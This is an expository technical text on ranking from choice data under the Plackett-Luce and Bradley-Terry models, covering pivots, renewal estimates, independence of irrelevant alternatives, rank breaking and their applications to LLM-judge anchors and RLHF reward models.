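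Lopsided pairs are still easy to order, since a single comparison is usually enough. Measuring how far apart they are takes more comparisons, and the number depends on the scale of measurement. If the best item b has a score of 1, another item i has a score of θ_i = p_ib/(1 − p_ib). The slope of this expression is 1/(1 − p_ib)² = (1 + θ_i)², so an error of η in the win rate becomes an error of between η and 4η in the score, and the error is smallest for the weakest items. If E's win rate against A lies between 0.005 and 0.015, E's score is known to within about 0.005, even though its rating is uncertain by about 190 points.

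### Comparing two items through a third

An algorithm can order two items without showing them together, by comparing each with a third item b. When the algorithm uses the same b for every item, b is called a pivot. With a pivot, 1,000 items require only 999 win rates instead of one for every pair. Subtracting one win probability against the pivot from the other gives

p_ib − p_jb = θ_b(θ_i − θ_j) / ((θ_i + θ_b)(θ_j + θ_b)).

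The difference between the probabilities that i and j beat b has the same sign as θ_i − θ_j, so sorting the items by their true probabilities of beating b gives the correct order for any b. The choice of b still matters because it changes the size of the difference, and an algorithm that has only observed win rates needs more comparisons when the difference is small.

If b is the best item, the denominator lies between 1 and 4, so the difference in win probabilities lies between (θ_i − θ_j)/4 and θ_i − θ_j. In *Active Ranking*, Saha and Gopalan allow any pivot with a score of at least 1/2 and show that the difference then lies between (θ_i − θ_j)/8 and 4(θ_i − θ_j). The formula supports tighter limits, with factors of 2/9 and 2. Under their lower limit, estimating every win rate to within ε/16 is enough to correctly order any two items whose scores differ by more than ε. With 2/9 in place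 of 1/8, an accuracy of ε/9 would be enough, which would reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of about three.

A near-best pivot therefore suits the additive criterion, which depends on score differences, but not the multiplicative criterion, which depends on how often one item in the pair beats the other. D beats E with probability 0.667, which is 0.167 above an even split. Against A, D wins with probability 0.0196 and E with probability 0.0099, a difference of only about 0.01. By a normal approximation, ordering D and E correctly nine times in ten takes about 15 direct comparisons, but about 500 comparisons of each with A. If the scores of D and E were ten times smaller, D would still beat E with probability 0.667, but ordering them by their results against A would take about ten times as many comparisons.

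Two items' win probabilities against the pivot differ most when θ_b = √(θ_i θ_j), which puts the pivot's log-score halfway between theirs. For D and E, such a pivot would have a score of 0.014 and the difference would be 0.17, so about 27 comparisons of each with the pivot would be enough. A pivot near the bottom makes the top items hard to tell apart. B and C's win probabilities differ by 0.14 against A but by less than 0.01 against E, because both almost always beat E.

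If all pairs matter equally, the best single pivot is one in the middle of the list, although it can't be halfway between every pair. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, observed this pattern in evaluations where one language model judges the answers of others. Popular benchmarks save money by comparing every model with a single pivot, called an "anchor". Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried each of 22 models as the anchor on 750 prompts and compared the resulting ranking with one based on all pairs. With the mid-level model Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.957, which corresponds to 5 misordered pairs out of 231. With o3, the strongest model, it was 0.818, or 21 misordered pairs. The weak model Llama 4 Maverick gave 20 misordered pairs.

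As the formula suggests, this happened because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts gave no information about the order of the losers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculate that separating two closely matched models takes 617 prompts that distinguish them, if one model gets the better verdict on 55% of those prompts. Only 45% of prompts distinguish a typical pair when o3 is the anchor, so the benchmark would need 1,372 prompts in total. Kendall's tau counts every misordered pair equally, whereas the additive criterion excuses mistakes among the weak models, so these results are not evidence against a near-best pivot under that criterion.

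### Near-certain preferences

The same arithmetic makes predictions unstable when a model must infer a missing comparison from two lopsided ones. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse three items i, j and k for which the data contain comparisons of i with k and of k with j, but none of i with j. Because odds multiply, the model fills the gap with

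p_ij = 1 / (1 + (1 − p_ik)(1 − p_kj) / (p_ik p_kj)).

They then ask how fast p_ij moves when p_ik changes and p_kj stays fixed. The slope simplifies to

p_ij(1 − p_ij) / (p_ik(1 − p_ik)).

Dividing by the denominator converts a change in the win probability between i and k into a change in log-score, and multiplying by the numerator converts that into a change in the win probability between i and j. The slope is large when one of i and k usually beats the other but i and j are evenly matched.

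In the paper's example, i beats k with probability 0.99 and k beats j with probability 0.02, so k is a weak pivot between two strong items. The formula gives p_ij = 0.67 and a slope of 22. Suppose two training runs on the same data learn values for p_ik that differ by about two percentage points, 0.9999 in one and 0.9801 in the other. The predicted chance that i beats j is then 0.995 in the first run and 0.50 in the second. (The paper reports 0.96 for the higher figure, but its formula gives 0.995.)

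Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the slope can exceed any number if the preferences are close enough to certain. The proof covers every model in which the win probability is a smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing function of the difference between two values, so replacing Gumbel noise with Thurstone's normal noise would not prevent this. How often the slope is large depends on the data. If p_ik and p_kj were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula for the Bradley-Terry model implies that the slope would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in about 0.3%. Large slopes are much more likely when the items compared are very unequal.

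Xu and Kankanhalli tested the prediction by training a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on artificial preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, one animal beat a second in 99% of the samples, and no sample compared the first animal with a third. The share of samples in which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first step should raise the probability that the first animal beats the third from 0 to 0.84. The trained models did show shifts from near 0 to near 1 after small changes in the data. But some large shifts occurred where the theory did not predict them, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that existing biases in the language model or difficulties in training may have caused them.

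They also show that the region of high sensitivity has a smaller area for rankings of three or more items under Plackett-Luce than for pairs under Bradley-Terry, and conclude that longer rankings may make preference models more robust. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, cite this as a theoretical advantage of training robots on rankings, but their experiments measure how often the robots succeed and do not test sensitivity.

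The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the theorem concerns how the probability of one whole ranking responds to the probability of another. Win probabilities between pairs follow the same formula under both models, so predicting a contest between i and j from their contests with k involves exactly the same slope under Plackett-Luce as under Bradley-Terry. The area of the sensitive region is also a rough guide, because it weights every combination of probabilities equally. The possible rankings of a set have probabilities that sum to 1, so most rankings of a large set have probabilities near 0, where the sensitive region lies. Longer rankings can still help in practice if they directly compare pairs that would otherwise be linked only through a distant third item.

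Near-certain preferences also affect the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the version in which the model generates new answers for people to compare during training. Here the reward of an answer is its log-score. If rewards can differ by as much as R, the slope p(1 − p) can be as small as about exp(−R), so a small error in a win probability can become an error in the reward about exp(R) times as large, which is about 22,000 times for R = 10. According to Chen and colleagues, every earlier guarantee for this setting required a number of samples that grew exponentially with R.

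They attribute part of the problem to weak comparison partners. Several earlier methods compare each new answer with one from a fixed reference model. Once training has improved the new answers, they nearly always win, even when they are far from the best possible. Chen and colleagues instead replace the partner at intervals with the latest trained model. Let a be the best possible answer, i the current answer and b the partner's answer. They prove that if the log-score of i exceeds that of b by at most 1, then

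ln θ_a − ln θ_i ≤ 20R(p_ab − p_ib).

The right-hand side contains the difference between two items' win probabilities against a pivot, and R appears as a factor instead of an exponent. If the pivot's score is comparable to the items' scores, the number of samples in the guarantee grows only polynomially with R.

### Counting wins between wins of the pivot

A score ratio can also be estimated without going through a win probability. Show a set that contains i and the pivot b again and again until b wins, and count how often i wins before that. Wins by other items do not affect the count. Among the queries that either i or b wins, b wins each with probability θ_b/(θ_i + θ_b), independently of the rest. The count W therefore has a geometric distribution: writing q for θ_i/(θ_i + θ_b), the chance that W equals w is q^w(1 − q). Its mean is

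q/(1 − q) = θ_i/θ_b.

The process starts afresh each time b wins, so mathematicians call the run of queries up to each of those wins a renewal cycle. An item's average number of wins per cycle, taken over many cycles, estimates the ratio of its score to b's, and a single series of queries provides an estimate for every item in the set. If each query shows all five answers in the running example and A is the pivot, then B wins 0.9 times per cycle on average, C 0.5 times, D 0.02 times and E 0.01 times.

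Saha and Gopalan prove a bound for the average over d cycles. Writing r for θ_i/θ_b, the chance that the average misses r by η or more is less than

2 exp(−2dη² / ((1 + r)²(η + 1 + r))).

For an item as good as the pivot, this bound gives about 6,050 cycles for an accuracy of 0.05 with 95% confidence. A single count has variance r(1 + r), and a normal approximation using that variance suggests that only about 3,070 cycles are actually needed.

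The renewal estimator is closely related to the win rate. If i has won w_i times and b has won w_b times, the win rate of i against b is w_i/(w_i + w_b), and its odds are w_i/w_b, which is also the average count per cycle. The two methods differ in when querying stops. After a fixed number of queries, w_b is random, so the ratio is biased, and it is undefined if b has never won. Stopping after a fixed number of wins by b makes the denominator constant and the estimate unbiased. The gap between two estimates also needs no correction for curvature, since θ_i/θ_b − θ_j/θ_b = (θ_i − θ_j)/θ_b. For a pivot with a score of at least 1/2, this gap is between one and two times the true score difference.

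Weak items remain hard to separate when they are compared with a near-best pivot. D and E differ by 0.01 wins per cycle, and ordering them correctly nine times in ten takes about 500 cycles.

The average length of a cycle is the total score of the items shown divided by θ_b, the pivot's score. When all five answers are shown, this is 2.43 queries if A is the pivot and 243 if E is. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* uses this relation to estimate each group's total score relative to a reference item, and sets the number of queries in proportion to it. A group with one strong item and many weak ones then needs fewer queries than a group of near-equals.

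The method was already used to decide which products a shop should display. In *MNL-Bandit* (2017), the pivot is the option of buying nothing. The shop offers the same selection until a customer leaves without buying, and a product's average sales per such cycle are an unbiased estimate of its score. Saha and Gaillard object that customers may tire of seeing the same selection, and that the earlier theory assumes buying nothing is at least as attractive as any single product. They instead estimate scores from win rates against the reference option, using p/(1 − p), which allows the selection to change after every query. A refined version of their method can also change the pivot, and in their simulations it improves most on the earlier approach when customers rarely leave without buying.

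## Independence of irrelevant alternatives and pairwise counts from subset choices

The renewal estimate can leave out wins by other items because the Plackett-Luce model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The same property lets an algorithm estimate pairwise win probabilities from choices over larger subsets.

### The ratio condition and Luce's choice axiom

A choice model satisfies IIA if

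Pr(i | S) / Pr(j | S) = Pr(i | S′) / Pr(j | S′)

for any two items i and j and any two subsets S and S′ that contain both. To check this for Plackett-Luce, write Θ for the total score of S. Then

Pr(i | S) / Pr(j | S) = (θ_i/Θ) / (θ_j/Θ) = θ_i/θ_j,

which does not depend on S. In the running example (A = 1.00, B = 0.90, C = 0.50, D = 0.02, E = 0.01), the odds of A over B are 0.526/0.474 when the two are shown alone, 0.417/0.375 when C joins them and 0.412/0.370 when all five are shown. Each ratio is 1.11.

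Luce's own axiom has a different form. Let R be a part of S that contains i, and let Pr(R | S) be the chance that a choice from S falls in R. The choice axiom requires

Pr(i | S) = Pr(R | S) × Pr(i | R).

The winner among the five answers is A, B, or C with probability 2.40/2.43 = 0.988, and A wins among those three with probability 0.417. A therefore wins among all five with probability 0.988 × 0.417 = 0.412.

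The axiom is equivalent to IIA. Dividing the axiom's equation for i by its equation for j cancels Pr(R | S) and leaves the ratio condition. Conversely, if the odds between items in R are the same in R as in S, the items' probabilities in R are their probabilities in S times a common factor. The probabilities in R must add up to 1, so the factor is 1/Pr(R | S).

Luce showed in 1959 that IIA also implies the Plackett-Luce formula, provided every item has some chance of winning. Let N be the set of all n items and define θ_i as Pr(i | N). Under IIA, the winning probabilities in any subset S are proportional to the θ_i. The winning probabilities in S add up to 1, so item i wins with probability θ_i/Θ. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) covers the case where some items have no chance. The person then chooses as if they first discarded every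 item that is not among the best under some fixed preference, then used Plackett-Luce to choose among the rest.

IIA also explains why pairwise odds multiply along a chain. Within one subset S, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C, because Pr(B | S) cancels. Under IIA, the odds in each separate pair equal the odds in the subset, so the pairwise odds multiply in the same way.

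### Arrow's condition of the same name

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the same name to a condition in his 1951 theorem about voting, where it applies to rules that combine individual preferences into one collective order. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, the condition compares two situations with the same people and options but different preferences. If each person ranks x against z the same way in both situations, the rule must also order x and z the same way in both. Under Luce's condition, the scores stay fixed and the set of options changes. It is also an assumption about how people choose, which data can contradict, whereas Arrow's is a requirement on the rule.

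A ranking method can rely on Luce's condition and violate Arrow's. In the encyclopedia's example, relabelled here, three voters hold the orders x y z, y z x and z x y in one situation, and y x z, z x y and y z x in the other. Each voter ranks x against z the same way both times. Suppose a rule uses y as a pivot and orders x and z by the number of voters who prefer each to y. In the first situation, x has two such voters and z has one, so x ranks above z. In the second, they have one each, so they tie.

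Luce nevertheless described his axiom in 1977 as a probabilistic version of Arrow's principle. The principle he meant is usually read as a condition on a single chooser, whose choice must not change when unchosen options are removed. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that the choice axiom implies this condition for the set of items with a positive chance of being chosen.

### From n^k subsets to n scores

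Without a condition like IIA, choices from one subset need not be informative about choices from another. A pool of 100 items has 75,287,520 subsets of size five, each with four free winning probabilities, so there are about 301 million unknown probabilities. Under IIA, 99 free numbers determine all of them. Without it, the number of unknowns for a fixed subset size k grows in proportion to n^k, where n is the number of items.

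In *PAC Battling Bandits*, Saha and Gopalan avoid the combinatorial explosion by recording only pairwise results. Their algorithms show subsets of k items but estimate pairwise win probabilities p_ij, and there are 4,950 of these for 100 items. In *Active Ranking*, they reduce this to one estimate per item by comparing every item with a pivot.

### The pairwise-estimate lemma

When every query in a series shows items i and j, possibly with others, and gives winner feedback, the estimate of p_ij is n_i/n_ij. Here n_i is the number of queries that i wins, and n_ij is the number that either i or j wins. If people see all five answers 100 times and choose A 41 times, B 37 times, C 21 times and D once, the estimate for A against B is 41/78 = 0.526, and the estimate for B against C is 37/58 = 0.638.

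Saha and Gopalan prove that for any whole number v and any error η between 0 and 1,

Pr(n_i/n_ij ≥ p_ij + η and n_ij ≥ v) ≤ exp(−2vη²).

The same bound holds for underestimating by η or more, so the chance of an error of at least η in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2vη²). Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for v direct comparisons of i and j, although here people never saw the two items alone.

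The proof is a coupling argument. It replaces the real choices with a simulation that has the same probabilities but settles every contest between i and j in advance:

1. Before the first query, toss an endless row of coins and leave them covered. Each coin shows i with probability p_ij and j otherwise.
2. For a query with subset S, decide at random whether the winner is one of i and j. The probability that it is one of them is (θ_i + θ_j)/Θ.
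3. If it is neither, draw the winner from the remaining items by Plackett-Luce.
4. If it is one of them, uncover the next coin, which determines whether i or j wins.

Item i then wins with probability (θ_i + θ_j)/Θ × θ_i/(θ_i + θ_j) = θ_i/Θ, as it should. The last step requires IIA, which ensures that the chance that i wins, given that i or j wins, is p_ij in every subset, so one row of coins can serve them all. Without IIA, that chance could differ between subsets, and each subset would need its own row of coins.

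In the simulation, n_ij is the number of uncovered coins and n_i/n_ij is the fraction of them that show i. For a fixed number m of coins, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of overestimating by at least η by exp(−2mη²), which is at most exp(−2vη²) when m is at least v. The number of uncovered coins is random, but if it is independent of what the coins show, averaging over its possible values preserves the bound.

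### Adaptive choice of subsets

That independence can fail when an algorithm reacts to earlier winners. Saha and Gopalan describe the lemma as a result for adaptively chosen subsets, but it requires that each subset depend only on the earlier subsets, not on who won. Their algorithms meet this condition because they show each subset a fixed number of times and start new counts for the next one.

A freely adaptive algorithm can bias the estimate. Suppose i and j are equally good, so p_ij is 0.5, and the algorithm shows the pair once, then shows it again only if j won. The estimate is 1 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4, and 0 with probability 1/4, so its average is 0.625.

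The estimate is biased, but the lemma's bound still holds. Proving this requires a bound that covers every number of coins from v upwards at once, since the algorithm may influence where the count ends. Let H_m be the number of the first m coins that show i, and imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and whose wealth after m coins is

exp(4η(H_m − m p_ij) − 2mη²).

The calculation behind Hoeffding's inequality shows that each coin multiplies this wealth by a factor whose mean is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches x is therefore at most 1/x. If the fraction of coins that show i is at least p_ij + η after some number m ≥ v of coins, the wealth is then at least exp(2mη²) ≥ exp(2vη²). The chance that this ever happens is thus at most exp(−2vη²). This bound holds for any rule for choosing subsets and stopping that does not use coins that are still covered.

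Saha and Gaillard restate the lemma with the original condition in their work on shop displays. The selection on display may change after every customer in response to earlier purchases, so the proof needs this stronger kind of argument.

Both versions require every counted query to include both i and j. An algorithm must leave out i's wins in queries without j, because j could not have won them.

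### Counted wins and queries

The bound depends on v, the number of queries that i or j won, not on the total number of queries. An accuracy of 0.05 with 95% confidence requires v = 738. If people see only A and B, every query counts, so this takes 738 queries. If they see all five answers, A or B wins 78% of the time, so it takes about 940. D and E win so rarely that the same accuracy for that pair takes about 60,000 queries.

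When a subset has k equally good items, one of the two items in a given pair wins a fraction 2/k of the queries on average. Counts for each pair therefore accumulate more slowly in larger subsets, but each query adds to the counts of several pairs.

The lemma does not guarantee that a pair will reach v wins. Saha and Gopalan handle this by looking at the item that wins most often. After T queries of a subset of size k, that item has won at least T/k of them, so every pair that includes it has at least T/k counted wins. Their algorithms therefore query each subset a number of times proportional to k.

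### Rank breaking

Rank breaking turns a response about a subset into pairwise wins. For winner feedback, the chosen item receives one win over each of the others. For top-m feedback, each listed item receives a win over every item listed after it and every unlisted item. If a person sees A, B, C and D and would rank them B, A, C, D, winner feedback gives B a win over each of A, C and D, and top-2 feedback also gives A a win over C and D.

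| Response | Pairwise wins | Number |
|---|---|---|
| B | B over A, B over C, B over D | 3 |
| B, then A | the same three, A over C, A over D | 5 |
| B, A, C, D | the same five, C over D | 6 |

A top-m response about k items gives (k − 1) + (k − 2) + … + (k − m) = m(2k − m − 1)/2 pairwise wins.

For winner feedback, rank breaking gives the same counts as the lemma. A win by i counts as i over j, a win by j counts as j over i, and a win by any other item does not change the counts for this pair.

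The argument extends to top-m feedback because IIA applies to each draw of a ranking until i or j is drawn. Each ranking therefore uses at most one coin per pair, and v becomes the number of responses that list i or j. More responses list i or j when m is larger, which is why top-m feedback reduces the number of samples needed.

Wins from the same response are not independent. If B is the favourite among A, B, C and D, it beats the other three through a single decision. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) notes that treating the pairs extracted from a response as Bradley-Terry data ignores this dependence. When respondents pick a winner from five equally good items, software that counts the four resulting wins as independent reports standard errors too small by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6.

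PAC proofs avoid the problem by applying the lemma to one pair at a time and adding up the failure probabilities, which is valid even if the pairs are dependent. To be right about all ten pairs in the running example with probability 0.95, an algorithm can allow each pair a failure probability of 0.005.

### Which comparisons to keep

Only some ways of breaking rankings into pairwise comparisons give consistent estimates, meaning estimates that converge to the true scores as the data grow. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) reduce consistency for complete rankings to the condition that i beats j with odds θ_i/θ_j among the comparisons a method keeps. They show that keeping all pairs satisfies this condition, while keeping only pairs of neighbours in the ranking violates it unless all scores are equal.

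The reason is visible in a single draw. Let X be the total score of the items that remain, i and j among them. The model draws i next with probability θ_i/X and j next with probability θ_j/X, so the odds are correct if the comparison counts wherever the other item lands later. Now suppose that it counts only if the other item comes immediately afterwards. The probability of i and then j is (θ_i/X) × θ_j/(X − θ_i), the probability of j and then i is (θ_j/X) × θ_i/(X − θ_j), and the odds become

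(X − θ_j) / (X − θ_i).

These equal θ_i/θ_j when only i and j remain. With more items left, they are closer to even unless the two scores are equal.

For rankings of A, B and C, the true odds of A over C are 2.00. Counting only the rankings where A and C are adjacent gives odds of 1.36 when they take the first two places and 2.00 when they take the last two, or 1.70 when the counts are combined. More data will not correct the combined figure, which still puts A and C in the right order but understates the gap between them.

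Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, prove the full rule for Plackett-Luce. If a method compares the item in some position with any lower-placed item, it must compare it with all lower-placed items. The breaking of top-m feedback described above follows this rule for the first m positions. Comparing only the last two positions also follows it, but comparing only the first two does not. (An example in the paper has these two cases the wrong way round for Plackett-Luce, which contradicts the theorem.)

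The rule depends on Gumbel noise. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that if the noise is symmetric, as in Thurstone's model, the only consistent way to break a complete ranking into pairs is to keep every pair. Treating a favourite among k items as k − 1 pairwise wins is therefore not valid under Thurstone's model when k is three or more.

In the 2013 paper's simulations with ten items, keeping all pairs estimated the scores about as accurately as a standard maximum-likelihood algorithm, and keeping neighbours did worse. The paper also uses 5,000 real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with the maximum-likelihood fit to all of them as the reference. Keeping all pairs again came closer to the reference than keeping neighbours, but not as close as maximum likelihood on the same number of rankings. The paper's explanation is that Plackett-Luce fits the sushi data poorly, and two consistent methods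 are guaranteed to agree in the limit only if the model is correct.

### Incomplete rankings

Keeping all known pairs can bias the estimated scores when people report only part of an order. Suppose people see A, B and C, with true scores of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.50, and name only their least favourite. If someone names C, breaking gives A over C and B over C. Under the model, C comes last with probability 0.518, B with 0.258 and A with 0.224, so the odds of A over C in the broken data are 0.518/0.224 = 2.32 instead of 2.00. A Bradley-Terry fit to these pairs converges to scores of 1.00, 0.87 and 0.43.

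*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes which comparisons are safe in such data. A separator is an item that has at least one item below it and whose order relative to every other item is known from the response. Each separator may be compared with all the items below it, provided these comparisons have equal weight. A report of the least favourite among three items contains no separator, so it offers no safe comparisons.

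In the paper's main example, a person's choices among six items show that a is above b and d, b is above c, c and d are above e, and e is above f. The order of 13 of the 15 pairs is known, but only a and e are separators. Only a's five wins and e's win over f are safe, so the other seven comparisons must be discarded. These include b over c, which is unsafe because the position of d relative to b and c is unknown.

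Maximum likelihood could use all the information in a partial ranking, but it has to add up the probabilities of every complete ranking that fits. If a person reports only which item is in tenth place, the sum for that one response can involve 9! = 362,880 orders of the items above it. Rank breaking replaces the sum with pairwise comparisons between the tenth-place item and each item below it. The estimator remains consistent even if different separators have different weights, and Khetan and Oh choose these weights to obtain the best error bound.

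### Pooling, merging and prediction

The lemma uses IIA to pool counts across subsets. An algorithm can add A's wins over B from queries that showed only A and B to those from queries that also showed C, D or E, because they all estimate the same probability, 0.526.

IIA also lets an algorithm combine results from separate groups to compare items that people never saw together. In *Active Ranking*, Saha and Gopalan divide the items other than the pivot into groups of k − 1 and add the pivot to each group. With 1,000 items and subsets of ten, this makes 111 groups. If A is the pivot in the running example and the groups are {A, B, C} and {A, D, E}, choices from the first group give B a score 0.90 times A's, and choices from the second give D a score 0.02 times A's. B's odds over D are then 45 to 1. This calculation requires that B's odds against A would have been the same if D and E had been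 offered instead of C.

The third use is to predict the probability of every choice from every subset, including subsets that nobody has seen, once the scores are known. For {B, C, D} the total score is 1.42, so B should win with probability 0.634, C with 0.352 and D with 0.014. These predictions can be badly wrong when IIA fails, for instance if C is a near-copy of B and takes most of its wins from B.

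## Choices that violate independence, and guarantees under weaker assumptions

Economists illustrate the failure of IIA with travellers who can take a car, a red bus or a blue bus. Suppose half prefer the car, half prefer a bus, and nobody cares about a bus's colour. The car then ties with each bus in a pairwise choice, and the buses tie with each other. When all three are on offer, the car still wins 1/2 of the choices and each bus wins 1/4. Under Plackett-Luce, three items that tie in pairs have equal scores, so each should win 1/3.

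An algorithm that shows all three options and counts wins will estimate the car's chance of beating the red bus as

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3,

although the true win probability is 1/2. More queries do not correct this error, because they only bring the estimate closer to 2/3. After 738 counted wins, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of 0.05 on either side of the estimate, and that interval almost never contains 1/2. The error probability δ does not cover the mistake either. It limits the chance of unlucky responses when the model is true, whereas here the typical responses mislead. If the algorithm adds an equal number of car-against-red-bus queries to the pool, the estimate converges to 4/7, or 0.571. It then depends on how often the algorithm shows each subset as well as on what people prefer.

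### Near-duplicate answers

A language model that answers the same question several times often produces answers that differ only in wording. In the running example, people prefer A to C with probability 0.667. Suppose they see C alongside three wordings of A, decide which content they prefer, and, if it is A, pick one of its wordings at random. C wins 1/3 of the choices and each version of A wins 2/9. Based on these counts, the estimated probability that C beats any one version of A is 0.60, but the true probability is 0.333. At ε = 0.05, this error is too large under both the additive and the multiplicative criterion.

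In general, let q be the fraction of people who prefer the content that appears in c versions. Each version wins q/c of the choices and the lone answer wins 1 − q, so the lone answer is chosen more often than any single version whenever q < c/(c + 1). Two versions are enough to reverse any majority below 2/3, and three are enough to reverse any majority below 3/4.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, produced this reversal in a reward model. They built two training sets of 800 queries, all asking whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Each query in the first set had one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and each query in the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with a prompt that asked for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of queries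 in both sets. On 1,000 test pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time after training on pairs, but less than 50% after training on sets of four.

The arithmetic above explains the result. Each of the three GPT-4 answers wins about 23% of the choices, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer, because the majority of 0.70 is below the threshold of 3/4. Since a language model made the choices, the experiment is evidence about how a Plackett-Luce fit handles such data, but it is little evidence of how often human judges produce them.

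Xu and colleagues also prove a general result for a population with two types of people, each of whom wants one kind of answer and picks at random among the answers of that kind. The language model in training generates the k answers in each subset, and each answer is of the popular kind with probability s. With unlimited data, the trained model ends up producing only the unpopular kind if the share of people who prefer the popular kind is below

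(s − s^k) / (1 − s^k − (1 − s)^k).

This expression is the average fraction of popular answers in the subsets that contain both kinds. For pairs it equals 1/2, so the majority prevails. For subsets of three it equals (1 + s)/3. If s is 0.8, the popular kind needs support from 60% of people for subsets of three and 66% for subsets of four, which approaches 80% as the subsets grow. The more often a language model already gives the answers that most people want, the larger the majority those answers need.

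Extrapolating from pairs to large sets can fail in the same way. Some training methods treat the probability that a language model generates an answer as the answer's score. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with ten wordings and 40% prefer an idea with a hundred. Pairwise choices then give each wording of the first idea 1.5 times the score of each wording of the second, so the model generates the first idea with a probability of only (10 × 1.5)/(10 × 1.5 + 100), or 0.13.

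### Mixed populations

IIA can fail for a population even if every person in it satisfies IIA. Suppose half the people choose among items x, y and z with scores 9, 3 and 1, and the other half are indifferent. In the first group, x beats y with probability 0.75, y beats z with probability 0.75, and x beats z with probability 0.90. Averaging each probability with the indifferent group's 0.50 gives population win rates of 0.625, 0.625 and 0.70. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two rates imply that the odds of x over z are (5/3)² = 25/9, a win probability of 0.735 rather than 0.70, so no scores fit all three rates.

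The same people also violate IIA when they see all three items. On average x wins 51.3% of these choices, y 28.2% and z 20.5%, so the estimated probability that x beats y is 0.645, compared with 0.625 in direct contests. The estimated order is still correct here, but some other mixtures have no order that agrees with all the pairwise win probabilities. For example, suppose three equal groups give x, y and z scores of (9, 3, 1), (1, 9, 3) and (3, 1, 9). Then x beats y with probability 0.75, 0.10 and 0.75 in the three groups, or 0.533 on average. By symmetry, y beats z and z beats x with the same average probability, so the preferences form a cycle.

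Choices can violate independence even when no one chooses at random. Tomkins (2017), in *When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice*, describes three types of user with fixed values. Half the users rank three options y, z, x, a quarter rank them x, z, y, and a quarter rank them z, x, y. When all three options are available, y is chosen half the time, and x and z are each chosen a quarter of the time. But when only two are available, x ties with y, and z beats x three times in four.

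Mixture models address the problem by giving each hidden group its own scores. Fang and colleagues call them appealing in practice but notoriously hard to analyse. Logged data add another difficulty if different people see different subsets. If a travel site shows more buses to people who like buses, it will record different odds between the car and the red bus in different subsets, even if the extra buses change nobody's choice. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) show that a model designed for context effects can also be derived from this kind of confounding. Assigning queries to people at random removes the confounding, but the effect of averaging over groups remains.

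### Evidence from human choices

Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, cite a large experimental literature that reports violations, and list three much-studied kinds:

- In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its wins from the option it resembles, as the second bus does.
- In the compromise effect, an option gains when a new option puts it in the middle of the range.
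- In asymmetric dominance, a decoy that is clearly worse than one option, but not clearly worse than the other, raises the share of the option that dominates it.

The decoy effect contradicts every random-utility model, because in such a model adding an option cannot raise another option's chance of having the highest utility. Most of these experiments compare choices from one pair with choices from one set of three. Seshadri and Ugander point out that the effects often conflict in direction and size, which makes it hard to predict what will happen in a large pool.

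In 2016, Austin Benson, Ravi Kumar and Andrew Tomkins looked for violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in records of everyday choices. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (2020) explains that their tests compare how often people choose one option over another with and without a third option in the set. If the difference is significant, the third option is not irrelevant to that pair. Tomkins describes applying the tests to clicks on types of Japanese restaurant in search results and to listeners' choices among the last three music genres they had played. On whether IIA holds, he says "Sometimes yes, sometimes no".

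*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander) strongly rejects IIA in two San Francisco datasets on how people travel to work and to the shops. More recently, *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) develops tests of IIA for choices in which people pick the item most like a given target, since the usual models of these choices also assume it.

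Violations of independence are easier to find in travel data because the options fall into obvious groups, such as cars and buses. The usual remedy there is nested logit, in which a person first chooses a group and then an item within it, with each choice following a Plackett-Luce formula. This handles the two buses correctly, but Tomkins notes that the options must separate cleanly into groups.

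### Testing the fit

The most direct evidence for votes on language models comes from *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025). Its test covers any model in which the win probability is a known function of the difference between two scores, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model. Half the votes are used to fit the scores, and the other half to estimate the squared distance between the actual and fitted win probabilities. The threshold is the value that this estimate exceeds in only 5% of many datasets simulated with the model true.

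Makur and Singh applied the test to votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, an earlier form of Arena, starting with the five models that had the most data and then adding others. They split the votes at random many times. Under both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone, about 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold for small groups of models, compared with about 60% for 21 models. They conclude that groups of around nine models fit well.

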